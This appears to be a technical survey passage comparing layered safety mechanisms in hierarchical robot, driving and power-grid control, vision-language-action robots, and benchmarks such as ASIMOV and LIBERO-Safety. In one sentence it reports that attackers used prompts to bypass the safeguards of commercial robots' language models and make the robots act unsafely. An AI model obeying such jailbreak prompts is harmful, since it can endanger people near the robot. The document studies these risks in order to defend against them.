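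## Protecting both levels at once (2025 and 2026)

Bresa's reflex can stop a movement that has become dangerous, but it doesn't screen out a bad target before the arm starts moving. Most methods that choose safe subgoals, by contrast, rely on the controller to reach each subgoal safely. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 put safety mechanisms at both levels. They differ in when each mechanism acts, and in what happens when the high-level choice proves too dangerous for the low level to carry out.

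### How ITES scores a subgoal

Gorbov and colleagues call their system ITES, for "Imagine To Ensure Safety". It extends HRAC, an earlier hierarchical method whose high-level policy learns to set subgoals about $k$ steps away. ITES adds a cost model, a network that estimates the probability $P_{\text{safe}}(g,s)$ that a subgoal $g$ is a safe place to be, given the robot's current state $s$. Leaving out the term that keeps subgoals within reach, the high-level policy learns by minimising

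$$L^h=-Q^h(s,g)-\beta^h P_{\text{safe}}(g,s)+\lambda\,Q_c^h(s,g).$$

Here $Q^h$ estimates the future reward after the policy sets the subgoal, and $\beta^h$ is the weight of the cost model. $Q_c^h$ is a cost critic, which estimates the cost from now until the end of the episode. This includes any cost on the way to the subgoal, so it counts against a safe place behind an obstacle. Its weight $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty that training adjusts by the rule

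$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+Q_c^h(s,g)-d\big),$$

where $d$ is the cost limit. The penalty grows while the expected cost is above the limit and shrinks once it is below.

Suppose the limit on expected cost is 25. A subgoal behind a wall has a 98% chance of being safe and an expected cost of 40, while one in the open has a 95% chance and an expected cost of 10. In the maze experiments $\beta^h$ is 800, so the cost model gives the hidden subgoal an advantage of 800 × 0.03 = 24 points. The cost critic gives the open one an advantage of $30\lambda$. As long as the policy chooses the hidden subgoal, the expected cost exceeds the limit and $\lambda$ grows. If the expected rewards are equal, the open subgoal becomes the better choice once $\lambda$ passes 0.8. The expected cost then falls to 10, below the limit, so $\lambda$ shrinks and the preference may swing back and forth during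 training.

The critic also does not count costs the robot has already incurred. A robot that has used 20 of its 25 points can still set a subgoal expected to cost 25 more, for an expected total of 45. HiLiTE, the earlier method with fixed subgoals, avoids this by adding an estimate of past cost.

### How ITES trains the motion

To make the robot less likely to break a rule on the way to a safe subgoal, ITES trains the low-level policy partly on imagined movements. It starts from a recorded state and draws a random number $n$ between 1 and $k-1$. The low-level policy then picks an action, the world model predicts the next state, and the two repeat this until they have simulated $n$ steps. The cost model scores only the last state, $\hat s_n$, and the policy learns by minimising

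$$L^l=-Q^l(s,a,g)-\beta^l P_{\text{safe}}(\hat s_n,s),$$

where $Q^l$ estimates the reward for approaching the subgoal.

Because every step is equally likely to be the last, over many repetitions this score averages out to the average safety of the imagined path. Gorbov and colleagues also tried adding up the scores of all the steps, but training became less stable and the policy less safe. They attribute this to exploding gradients (learning signals that grow out of control over a long chain of predictions) and the world model's accumulating errors.

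Averaging suits their tasks, in which the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends in a danger zone, but it works less well when the danger is a single violent collision. If one of 19 imagined steps is certainly unsafe and the others are certainly safe, the path still scores 18/19, or about 95%.

All of this happens during training. The paper's introduction describes the world model as verifying actions before the robot executes them, but the published algorithm uses it only to train the low-level policy. While the robot moves, the system runs the two policies without any further check. The low-level policy chooses a new action at every step, so it can respond to what it observes in ways it has learned. But the system has no way to halt a movement that starts to go wrong, and in the maze experiments each subgoal lasts for 20 steps.

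### Results within a cost limit

Gorbov and colleagues tested ITES in simulation, with five training runs per task. In two tasks, a four-legged "ant" had to walk through a maze, C-shaped in one and W-shaped in the other, and incurred a cost whenever it came too close to a wall. In the third, a robot arm had to push an object to a target without moving it through a danger zone. The table compares ITES with the most successful single policy on each task and with SafeDreamer, a leading safe learning method that plans with a world model.

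| Task | Cost limit | ITES: success, cost | Best single policy: success, cost | SafeDreamer: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88%, 15.2 ± 17.3 | 38%, 83.6 | 0%, 13.0 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35%, 183 ± 16.5 | 5%, 154 | 0%, 216.3 |
| Pusher | 25 | 42%, 12.8 ± 0.9 | 5%, 54.7 | 0%, 6.7 |

In the C-shaped maze, SafeDreamer and two other methods stayed within the cost limit but never reached the goal. Gorbov and colleagues explain that these agents mostly stood still. The reward depended on the straight-line distance to the goal, and the path around the wall first leads away from the goal. An agent that avoids any short-term loss of reward therefore stops at the wall, where it incurs little cost. The soft robot in the SRL-VIC experiments had few violations for the same reason.

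ITES stayed within the limit on average in all three tasks, but the claim that it did so consistently across training runs is doubtful for the C-shaped maze. If all five runs had stayed within the limit of 25 there, with an average cost of 15.2, their standard deviation could be at most about 14. The reported figure is 17.3, so if it is the standard deviation across the five runs, at least one run exceeded the limit. The limit of 200 in the W-shaped maze is also generous. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so a cost of 183 means the ant spent more than a third of that time too close to a wall.

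Much of ITES's advantage in reaching the goal comes from using a hierarchy at all. In the C-shaped maze, HRAC reached the goal about as often as ITES, both in its plain form, which ignores safety, and with a Lagrange multiplier on its high-level policy. ITES reduced the cost by 42% compared with the Lagrange version, which is a better measure of what ITES's cost and world models contribute. On a shorter navigation task with a reward only at the goal, the best single policy came much closer to ITES, scoring 7.6 against ITES's 8.6, and had a lower cost than ITES.

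The mazes also favour learned subgoals because their hazards never move. The ant observes its own position and joints but not the walls, so the cost model has to memorise where the danger zones are. After the initial 30,000 random steps, the cost model recognised only 20% to 30% of the dangerous states, and it took about 500,000 steps to become reliable. It would have to learn a new maze from scratch, which would again require the ant to enter danger zones.

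### Removing safety from one level at a time

Gorbov and colleagues tested what each level contributes by training ITES in the C-shaped maze with safety at only one level. High-level safety alone removed most of the cost. Adding low-level safety reduced the cost further and made it vary less. Without low-level safety, the ant set safe subgoals but sometimes broke the rule while walking to them.

The experiment doesn't fully separate choice from execution. The high-level cost critic also learns from costs incurred on the way to a subgoal, so the high level can compensate for an unsafe low-level policy by setting subgoals that are easier to reach.

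Another test, on a navigation task, used ITES without the high-level policy but with the imagined steps. This version was much less safe than the full ITES. It could imagine only 10 steps ahead because the world model's predictions became inaccurate over longer periods. The full ITES also imagines only 10 steps ahead, but its high-level policy has already taken the rest of the route into account and placed the next subgoal within that range.

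### Barrier functions under a cooperative policy

*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) uses a hard constraint at the low level instead of a learned tendency. The system controls between 15 and 40 simulated cars passing through the same junction or tollgate. A high-level policy picks one of five skills for each car: cruise, speed up, slow down, change lane to the left, or change lane to the right. The cars learn together which choices keep traffic moving, but after training each car chooses from its own observations.

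At every control step, a small optimisation problem turns the skill into a steering and acceleration command $a$. In simplified form, it is

$$\min_{a,\,e}\ a^{\top}Ha+F^{\top}a+w\,e\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot b_j+\alpha b_j\ge 0\ \text{ for all } j,\qquad \dot V+\eta V\le e .$$

Each $b_j$ is a control barrier function for another car, an obstacle or the edge of the road. $V$ measures how far the car is from completing its skill, for example as the squared difference between its actual and desired speeds. The second condition requires $V$ to shrink, but the slack $e$ lets the car violate this condition with a penalty set by $w$. The barrier conditions have no slack, so they take priority over the skill.

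Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s has the skill "speed up", with a target of 12 m/s. Then $V=(10-12)^2=4$ and $\dot V=-4a$. With $\eta=0.5$, the car meets the second condition without slack if it accelerates at 0.5 m/s² or more. Another car then cuts in, and the barrier condition permits only braking at 1 m/s² or harder. The optimiser brakes at 1 m/s², which requires a slack of 4 + 2 = 6. "Speed up" is still the car's current skill, so it accelerates again as soon as the barrier condition allows.

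Reinforcement learning sets quantities in the optimisation problem, such as $H$, $\alpha$ and the size of the safety region around each car, rather than outputting the command itself. The low-level policy can therefore learn when to brake early and when to drive closer, but it can't switch a barrier off. The safety proof applies to whichever region the network sets, so if that region is too small, a car can meet every condition and still be too close to its neighbour.

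Ahmad and colleagues compared the system with other methods for groups of cars and with versions of itself that lacked one part. The table gives the share of cars that reached their destination.

| Scenario | Full system | Random choice of skills | No barrier conditions | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 99% | 94% | 0% | 48% |
| Intersection | 97% | 86% | 14% | 73% |
| Roundabout | 99% | 68% | 0% | 85% |
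| Bottleneck | 99% | 65% | 0% | 75% |
| Tollgate | 99% | 91% | 0% | 11% |

Two methods that limit average cost, as in a CMDP, did even worse than the best competing method and never got more than 34% of cars to their destination. However, only Ahmad and colleagues' method had a barrier filter built on a model of how a car moves. The filter probably explains why their cars almost always succeeded from the start of training, before the policies had learned much.

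The low level matters far more here than in ITES. Most cars still arrived when skills were chosen at random, though in the bottleneck they took almost four times as long, after adjusting for the success rate. Without barriers, hardly any arrived. One reason is that other cars move, so a choice made at the start of a skill can't account for everything they will do. Another is that the replacement controller in this test ignored safety completely, and a high-level policy with only five skills couldn't make up for that. The two sets of experiments show how each design divides the work between the levels, but don't establish that one level is more important in general.

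Between 1% and 3% of cars still failed, despite the proof of safety. The barrier conditions use a simplified model of a car, while the simulator uses more detailed physics. Each command also lasts about 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 2 m. Because the conditions have no slack, a car with traffic on several sides may have no permitted command, which the proof does not cover.

### Driving on two timescales

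In *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025), rising danger can both change a car's command and end its skill, whereas in HMARL-CBF it can only change the command. Once a second, a high-level policy chooses a lane and a target point in it, and the system draws a smooth path to that point. Every 0.1 seconds, a low-level policy outputs a steering angle and an acceleration.

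Both levels use the same measure of risk, $K$. It is an average over points along the planned path, based on how close each point comes to the most threatening of up to six surrounding cars. Points near the car count for more. The safety mechanism then works as follows:

1. Before a path starts, the system compares its risk with a threshold. If the path is too risky, the system considers one alternative for each lane and picks the one with the highest expected reward among those below the threshold. If none is below it, the system takes the least risky.
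2. At every low-level step, the system measures the risk again. If it is too high, the system searches between the policy's command and that of a cautious rule-based controller, and runs the command with the highest expected reward.
3. If the risk was acceptable at the start but has since crossed the threshold, the system also ends the current high-level action, and the high-level policy chooses again.

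The second rule doesn't guarantee a safer command, because the search includes the policy's original command and the car carries it out if the network predicts that it will earn the most reward. Protection at this step depends on how well the network has learned the penalties for risk.

In symbols, the high-level action that began at time $t$ ends early after $i$ low-level steps if

$$\eta K^l_{t+i}\ \ge\ K_{\text{th}}\quad\text{and}\quad \eta K^h_t\ <\ K_{\text{th}} .$$

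$K^h_t$ is the risk at the start, $K^l_{t+i}$ is the current risk, and $K_{\text{th}}$ is the threshold. The weight $\eta$ grows during training to keep the policy from becoming too conservative early on, so the mechanism is least sensitive at the start of training, when the policy is worst.

Suppose a car at 12.6 m/s starts a lane change that looks safe, and after 0.3 seconds another driver accelerates into the gap. The high-level policy can choose again after the car has travelled about 4 m, rather than the almost 13 m it would travel during a fixed one-second decision. Under the second condition, however, a new danger doesn't end the decision early if the system has already replaced the policy's first proposal for being too risky. The car then has only the low-level correction until the full second has passed.

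Jin and colleagues trained the system in a highway simulator and tested it there and on HighD, a dataset of real traffic. The safety mechanism lowered the collision rate from 0.07% to 0.03% in the simulator and from 0.05% to 0.02% on HighD. The average speed in the simulator fell only from 12.7 to 12.6 m/s. They tested across 100 episodes but don't say what the collision rates are percentages of. The rates are too low to be percentages of 100 episodes, so the number of collisions is unclear.

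A single policy that controlled the car directly had an even lower collision rate in the simulator, 0.01%. It drove at only 8.9 m/s and changed lanes about once per episode, while the full system changed lanes eight times. Jin and colleagues call this policy over-conservative and exclude it from their safety comparison. Like the motionless ants, it had fewer accidents partly because it attempted less. Jin and colleagues tested the safety mechanism only as a whole, so the results don't show how much ending high-level actions early contributes.

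### A shield for power grids

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, applies a similar division to power grids. A policy proposes to connect or disconnect lines, change the output of generators, or reroute the current. The main danger is an overloaded line, because its failure pushes current onto other lines and can cause a blackout. A line's loading $\rho$ is its load divided by its thermal limit, and should stay at or below 1.

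A shield simulates the proposed action one step ahead and predicts the loading of every line. If any predicted loading is above 1, the shield searches a small list of actions that tend to relieve overloads. Of those that pass the same test, it picks the one that differs from the proposal in the fewest controls. For example, if the policy proposes adjusting three generators and only one adjustment causes the overload, the shield would pick an action that keeps the other two, if the list has one that passes. Elsewhere the paper describes a somewhat longer simulation and a fixed conservative fallback, so the exact procedure is uncertain.

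The policy learns from reward alone, without any information about the shield. Malik argues that this lets the policy concentrate on strategy and makes it easier to transfer to another grid, since the shield enforces the limits there too. Without information about the shield, the policy may also keep proposing actions the shield rejects. Malik considers the number of vetoes useful to measure, because frequent vetoes show that the policy is poorly matched to the limits.

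Malik tested the design in a power-grid simulator, with episodes of up to 200 steps. Over 30 episodes on a small grid, a trained policy kept the network running for 164 steps on average without the shield and 188 steps with it. Average peak loading fell from 0.92 to 0.89 with the shield. When actions were chosen at random, the network ran for only 102 steps even with the shield.

That last figure contradicts the paper's description of the shield as a guarantee against catastrophic failure. An action can keep every line within its limit at the next step and still lead to an irrecoverable state, where the shield has no safe action available. Avoiding such states requires a policy that plans ahead. Malik reports that in a harder test with forced line failures, a single policy without the shield usually failed within 50 steps, while the full hierarchical system survived whole episodes with few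 vetoes.

The policy and the shield in this system differ more in authority than in speed. In the paper's published procedure, the policy makes one proposal per time step and the shield checks it once, although the paper places the two on different timescales. The shield therefore works like the filters that check each action in advance, and it doesn't monitor the grid between steps.

### When the two levels disagree

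The table shows what each design lets the low level do once it detects a danger.

| System | Low-level command | High-level action |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbov and colleagues | Policy runs it unchecked | Stays in force for a fixed number of steps |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Barrier conditions overrule the skill | Continues until it is complete or times out |
| Jin and colleagues | System may shift it towards a cautious command | Can end early, and the high level chooses again |
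| Malik | Grid receives whichever action the shield approves | Shield can replace it before it starts |

In ITES, reaching the subgoal and staying safe can conflict only within the low-level policy. If the subgoal lies across a danger zone, the policy balances the reward for getting closer against the imagined risk, using weights the designer set before training. It may go around, stop at the edge or cut through. The cost incurred signals the problem to the high-level policy, which can set a different subgoal later.

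Overruling the command but keeping the skill works well for brief conflicts. A car that brakes briefly can then continue its skill without a new decision. In a longer conflict, the car may get stuck because the skill keeps producing commands that the barriers block. Ahmad and colleagues saw this when they narrowed the lanes at the intersection from 3.5 to 3.25 m. Some cars that tried to change lanes from the inside got stuck until they ran out of time, and others hit the edge of the road. The share of successful cars fell from 97% to 90%. The time limit on each skill eventually lets the high level choose another skill, but until then a car blocking an intersection may endanger others.

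Ending the high-level action avoids this wait. It also allows more responses, since a low-level correction can brake or swerve but only the high-level policy can decide to use another lane. Jin and colleagues give priority to the high level so that the car stays safe over a longer period. However, their system uses the same risk threshold to approve a path and to abandon it. If the risk of a lane change hovers around that threshold, the car could repeatedly start and abandon it, which other drivers would find hard to predict. Requiring a clearly lower risk to start than to continue would make this less likely. After an interruption, Bresa gives the next choice to a recovery policy instead of the policy whose plan has just failed.

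A second level of protection also adds less if both levels make the same mistakes. If each level misses 10% of dangers, only 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but close to 10% do when their errors mostly overlap. In ITES, both levels learn from the same cost model, so if that model hasn't learned that a zone is dangerous, the high level could set a subgoal there and the low level could walk through it. Jin and colleagues' system uses the same risk measure and the same observations of surrounding cars at both levels. If a motorcycle were missing from those observations, neither the choice of lane nor the correction 0.1 seconds later would account for it.

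## Robots that follow language: a harmless task and a harmless motion (2025 and 2026)

The driving and power-grid systems chose among options that their designers had approved in advance, such as changing lanes or disconnecting a line. A robot that follows language has no such list. Its user can ask for anything, including something dangerous. Even when the request is harmless, the robot's arm can hit something while carrying it out.

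### From an instruction to a chunk of commands

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns an instruction and camera images into robot commands. Google DeepMind built the VLA in *Gemini Robotics* (2025) on Gemini 2.0, its general-purpose model for text and images. VLAs usually learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, and developers increasingly refine them with reinforcement learning, as Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *LIBERO-Safety*.

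Some instructions are harmful because of what they mean. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, give the example of handing a hot cup of coffee to a child. Even a smooth, collision-free handover would still be unsafe, so the robot has to reject the task in its high-level decision. Researchers call this semantic safety. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, gave a simulated robot a harmless instruction, "Put the bowl on top of the cabinet", but the arm hit an obstacle on the way and failed the task. The collision is a failure of physical safety and an execution hazard.

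Some cases belong to both groups. Jindal and colleagues also mention a box that may be too heavy to lift. Whether "lift the box" is safe then depends on the robot's motors as well as the words.

Many VLAs output a chunk, a short sequence of commands that the robot carries out before the model processes a new image. In the simulations by Hu and colleagues, the robot receives 20 commands a second, and a full-strength command moves the gripper at 0.2 m/s along one axis, or 1 cm per command. If the model issues eight commands at a time, the gripper travels up to 8 cm in the 0.4 seconds before the model processes another image, and a person's hand moving at 1 m/s covers 40 cm. Each command is a low-level action, but the chunk as a whole behaves like a high-level one because the model can't revise it partway through.

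### Training a language-following robot under a cost limit

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the model itself, treating the training problem as a constrained Markov decision process with a limit on average cost. They started from SPOC, a model that had learned household tasks by imitation, and trained it further in simulated homes. The three tasks were to find an object, to pick one up, and to find one and then pick it up.

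The robot incurs a cost of 1 each time it breaks one of five rules. It must not:

- get stuck or collide in a tight corner
- hit something that it saw earlier but that has left its view
- damage fragile objects near its target
- knock down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touch dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

Some of these violations develop over several steps, but the whole cost is assigned to the last step, so the training signal doesn't directly show which earlier step caused the violation.

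In simplified form, training maximises

$$\frac{J_r-\lambda J_c}{1+\lambda},$$

where $J_r$ is the expected reward, $J_c$ is the expected cost and $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier like the one in ITES. With $\lambda=4$, reward has a weight of 0.2 and cost a weight of 0.8. The division by $1+\lambda$ keeps the updates from growing along with the penalty. The researchers set the limit at 20% of the cost that FLaRe, an earlier method that trains only for task success, had reached by the end of its training.

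The table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts the cost from the reward.

| Task | SafeVLA: success, cost | FLaRe: success, cost | FLaRe with penalty: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 86.5%, 1.9 | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 |
| Pick up an object | 92.8%, 0.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 |
| Find and pick up | 63.7%, 8.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 |

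Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report an 83.58% reduction in total cost over the three tasks compared with FLaRe. The combined task accounts for more than two thirds of FLaRe's total, and on this task their robot still incurred a cost of about 8 per episode. A robot that keeps pushing against a door adds to the cost at every step, so a cost of 8 may reflect fewer than eight separate accidents.

Two rules, on corners and on objects that had left the robot's view, accounted for about 97% of the improvement over FLaRe. Both mainly concern movement. The rule against touching dangerous equipment depends most on knowing what an object is, and its cost rose from 0.020 to 0.065. Such contact was so rare that the increase may be due to chance, but the result is not evidence that the robot had become better than FLaRe at avoiding objects that are dangerous in themselves.

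The system's safety and success depended heavily on the hazards in its training scenes. When it was trained in simple one-room scenes without hazards, its cost on the search task was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. Unfamiliar conditions also made the system less safe. With changed colours, its average cost on the combined task rose to 15.3, although success fell only to 60.2%.

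The team also ran the trained policy on a real two-armed robot for one pick-up task. They report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give no success rate or collision count. Other software first converted the camera images into object positions, so the test provides little evidence about whether the model itself can recognise hazards in real images.

Later methods change how the model is trained. *ShieldVLA* (2026) learns a safety critic from camera images. The model learns to earn reward in states the critic rates as safe, and to recover when it is near unsafe ones. The paper reports an average cost reduction of 57% and a success rate 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's, across five benchmarks. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the model on costs predicted by a video world model, so the robot can learn about some dangers without causing them.

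Hu and colleagues object that such training is expensive, is hard to apply to an existing model, and treats safety as a soft goal. The comparison with the penalised FLaRe suggests that SafeVLA's cost limit is stricter than a fixed penalty, but it still limits only the average cost. The method doesn't check the robot's commands after training, so the robot's safety in a new kind of room depends on how well the model generalises.

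### A barrier filter on each command

Hu and colleagues leave the VLA unchanged and put a filter after it. Their system, AEGIS, works as follows:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction and a camera image, and names the single obstacle most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton.
2. An object detector finds this obstacle in the image, and depth cameras supply its position as a cloud of points.
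3. The system fits an ellipsoid around the points and another around the gripper.
4. Before each command runs, a small optimisation problem replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies a barrier condition on the gap between the two ellipsoids.

The first step requires some understanding of the task. If the instruction is to pick up the milk carton, a filter that treats every object as an obstacle would never let the gripper reach it.

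With $h$ for the gap and $u$ for the command, the problem in the last step is

$$\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{VLA}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h\ \ge\ -10\,h .$$

At a gap of 1 cm, the gripper may approach at no more than 0.1 m/s. At 2 cm the limit is 0.2 m/s, the gripper's top speed along one axis, so in a straight approach along that axis the filter intervenes only within the last 2 cm.

This is why the filter has to check every command in a chunk. At 20 commands a second, the fastest permitted command uses up half the remaining gap before the next check. If the filter approved 0.2 m/s at a gap of 2 cm and then let eight commands run at that speed without checking again, they would call for 8 cm of travel, and the gripper would hit the obstacle a quarter of the way through the chunk. The model can receive new observations of the scene less often, as long as the obstacle doesn't move.

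Each run of the filter took 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2% of the control cycle, which lasted about 19 milliseconds. A large vision-language model probably can't search for obstacles again in that time, so the filter may be using obstacle positions from an earlier image. Hu and colleagues leave fast-moving obstacles to future work.

They tested AEGIS on π0.5, an existing VLA, with 16 simulated tasks. Each task had one version with an obstacle near the target object and another with an obstacle in the arm's path, and the robot attempted each version 50 times. A collision did not end the attempt. The table shows the results when the model controlled both the gripper's position and its orientation.

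| Task group | π0.5 alone: no collision | π0.5 alone: success | With AEGIS: no collision | With AEGIS: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 59.3% | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 60.0% | 76.5% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 57.5% | 71.3% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 54.3% | 59.8% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 57.8% | 68.9% | 67.5% |

Without the filter, the robot succeeded in 57.8% of attempts but avoided collisions in only 17.1%. So at least 40% of attempts succeeded despite a collision, and measuring only success would not have revealed those collisions.

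In most groups the filter also raised the success rate, because the robot no longer hit obstacles in front of its target. But on the long tasks, success fell by 8 percentage points. Hu and colleagues explain that avoiding an obstacle can leave the arm in a position that the model rarely saw in training, such as unusually high above the table. The robot may then behave erratically and never get back to the task.

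About 31% of attempts with AEGIS still included a collision, despite a proof that the gripper can't touch the obstacle. The proof assumes that the system has found the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to failures of this assumption. The system may identify the wrong object or misjudge its location. It also discards the farthest 20% of the measured points as likely errors, which can make an obstacle seem smaller than it is. The filter protects only the gripper, so the elbow may also hit something. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) aims to protect the arm as well and to handle moving obstacles.

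The researchers also tested the system on a real Franka arm, using two tasks with two obstacle arrangements each. The model ran at 15 Hz and the arm's controller at 1,000 Hz. The unfiltered model hit the obstacles and the filtered one avoided them. The evidence is a video without collision counts, so it shows that the system can work on a real arm but not how often.

Barrier functions can also enforce semantic constraints, which are rules that depend on what the objects are. According to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), Brunke and colleagues did this without changing the underlying policy. A rule such as "don't carry a full cup over a laptop" could become a forbidden region above the laptop, and a filter could check at every step that the cup stays out of it. Another system still has to recognise the laptop and identify the risk of water damage.

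*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trains a run-time monitor to warn when a VLA is about to fail, including on tasks the monitor has not seen, so that the robot can stop, backtrack or ask for help. However, a monitor that predicts only task failure could miss harm done during successful attempts. In the AEGIS tests, many of the unfiltered model's collisions happened in such attempts.

### Meaning and motion in Gemini Robotics

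Google DeepMind divides the work of keeping robots safe between models and conventional safety equipment. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system with several layers of safety. At the top, the system reasons about an action's meaning and safety before acting. At the bottom, it triggers low-level physical safety systems when needed, for example to avoid a collision. Gemini Robotics 2 also combines traditional physical safety measures with safety frameworks for AI (Google DeepMind, 2026).

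The models' abilities help explain this division. *Gemini Robotics* reports that Gemini 2.0 can draw a plausible path for a gripper across an image but can't do complex motion planning, such as avoiding obstacles. The newer reasoning model outputs only text, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). It can reject a task or tell another component to slow down, but it can't move the joints itself.

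If the bottom layer acts only when the reasoning model triggers it, it will miss every danger that the model misses. A collision limit that is always on avoids this dependence. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), which describes a control system for robots run by AI agents, gives the most authority to the innermost layer, the robot's own built-in safeguards. Further out, it checks which components may work together, how they translate an abstract action into commands, and which of those commands may reach the robot. It also records safety interventions separately from ordinary failures, so if a safeguard stops an arm before it reaches the cup, the planner can tell why it stopped and need not simply try the same movement again.

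Google DeepMind developed the ASIMOV series of tests for the top layer. The first version, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), tests judgements about meaning. The paper also tries to improve those judgements with a "constitution", a set of written rules that the model uses. Such tests are needed partly because attackers had already used prompts to bypass the safeguards of commercial robots' language models and make the robots behave unsafely.

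ASIMOV-2.0, the version by Jindal and colleagues, comes closer to physical safety. It tests whether models understand the risk of injury, notice danger developing in a video, and stay within the limits of a particular robot's body, such as its maximum force or reach. According to *ARC* (2026), the leading 2025 models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all had violation rates of at least 30% when they had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. IT Brief UK reports that Google DeepMind has since called Gemini Robotics ER 2 its safest robotics model so far on this benchmark.

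*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* also finds a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Small models and models given less computing time per answer typically judge danger less accurately. Careful reasoning therefore fits best before the robot moves. Once the arm is moving, an accurate warning that arrives a second late may be less useful than a crude distance check that runs at every control step.

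### Whether a score at one level predicts the other

Cui and colleagues test the safety of both execution and high-level decisions in one benchmark, LIBERO-Safety, which has 75 simulated tasks. In the 60 physical tasks, the robot has to grasp tools by a safe part, work near people, and avoid obstacles on a table or in a person's hand. Any violation ends the attempt and counts as a failure. In the other 15 tasks, a model sees a picture and an instruction and has to judge whether the action is safe, but doesn't move a robot.

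The researchers fine-tuned eight VLAs for the physical tasks on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. The best overall, π0.5, succeeded in 35% to 89% of attempts, depending on the task's type and difficulty. They gave the tasks about meaning to two other models, RoboBrain2.0 and RynnBrain-CoP. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly malicious instructions, but only 40% of those with a physical hazard and 20% of those with a subtle trap. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56%, 72% and 36%, respectively.

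Because no model took both sets of tests, the results can't show whether models that are good at refusing harmful tasks also move more safely. No published study seems to have measured both kinds of safety on the same robot system and compared the scores. A direct test would give one system harmful and harmless instructions in cluttered and clear scenes, and record refusals and collisions separately.

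Some indirect evidence suggests that a robot can have one of the two abilities without the other. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues garbled the instructions to SafeVLA, its success rate on the search task fell from 86.5% to 29.6%, but its cost rose only from 1.9 to 2.5. The robot no longer understood its task but still moved fairly safely. With FLaRe, merely replacing words with synonyms lowered the success rate from 82.2% to 57.0% and raised the cost from 12.4 to 41.5. Confusion about the task can therefore also make the motion more dangerous, depending on how the model was trained. Neither experiment measured whether the robot would refuse a harmful request.

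*LEASH* (2026) has separate gates for tasks and for actions. It reports that Gemini 4 Argon has strong spatial understanding but sometimes ignores the policy it is supposed to follow, and that 13 of its unsafe actions got past the action gate. The task gate also performed clearly worse on a physical robot than in simulation, so a good score in simulation may not predict even task-level safety on a physical robot.

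In LIBERO-Safety, too, robots often avoided collisions without completing the task. In the hardest tests with objects in a person's hand, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of attempts and collided in 10.0%. In most of the rest, it failed without hitting anything. Across the benchmark, such failures included stopping too cautiously, moving back and forth until time ran out, and making a stable, collision-free grasp of the wrong object. Picking up the wrong bowl wastes a little time, but a robot asked to fetch a drink can hand someone a bottle of cleaning fluid, even when the instruction and the motion are both harmless.
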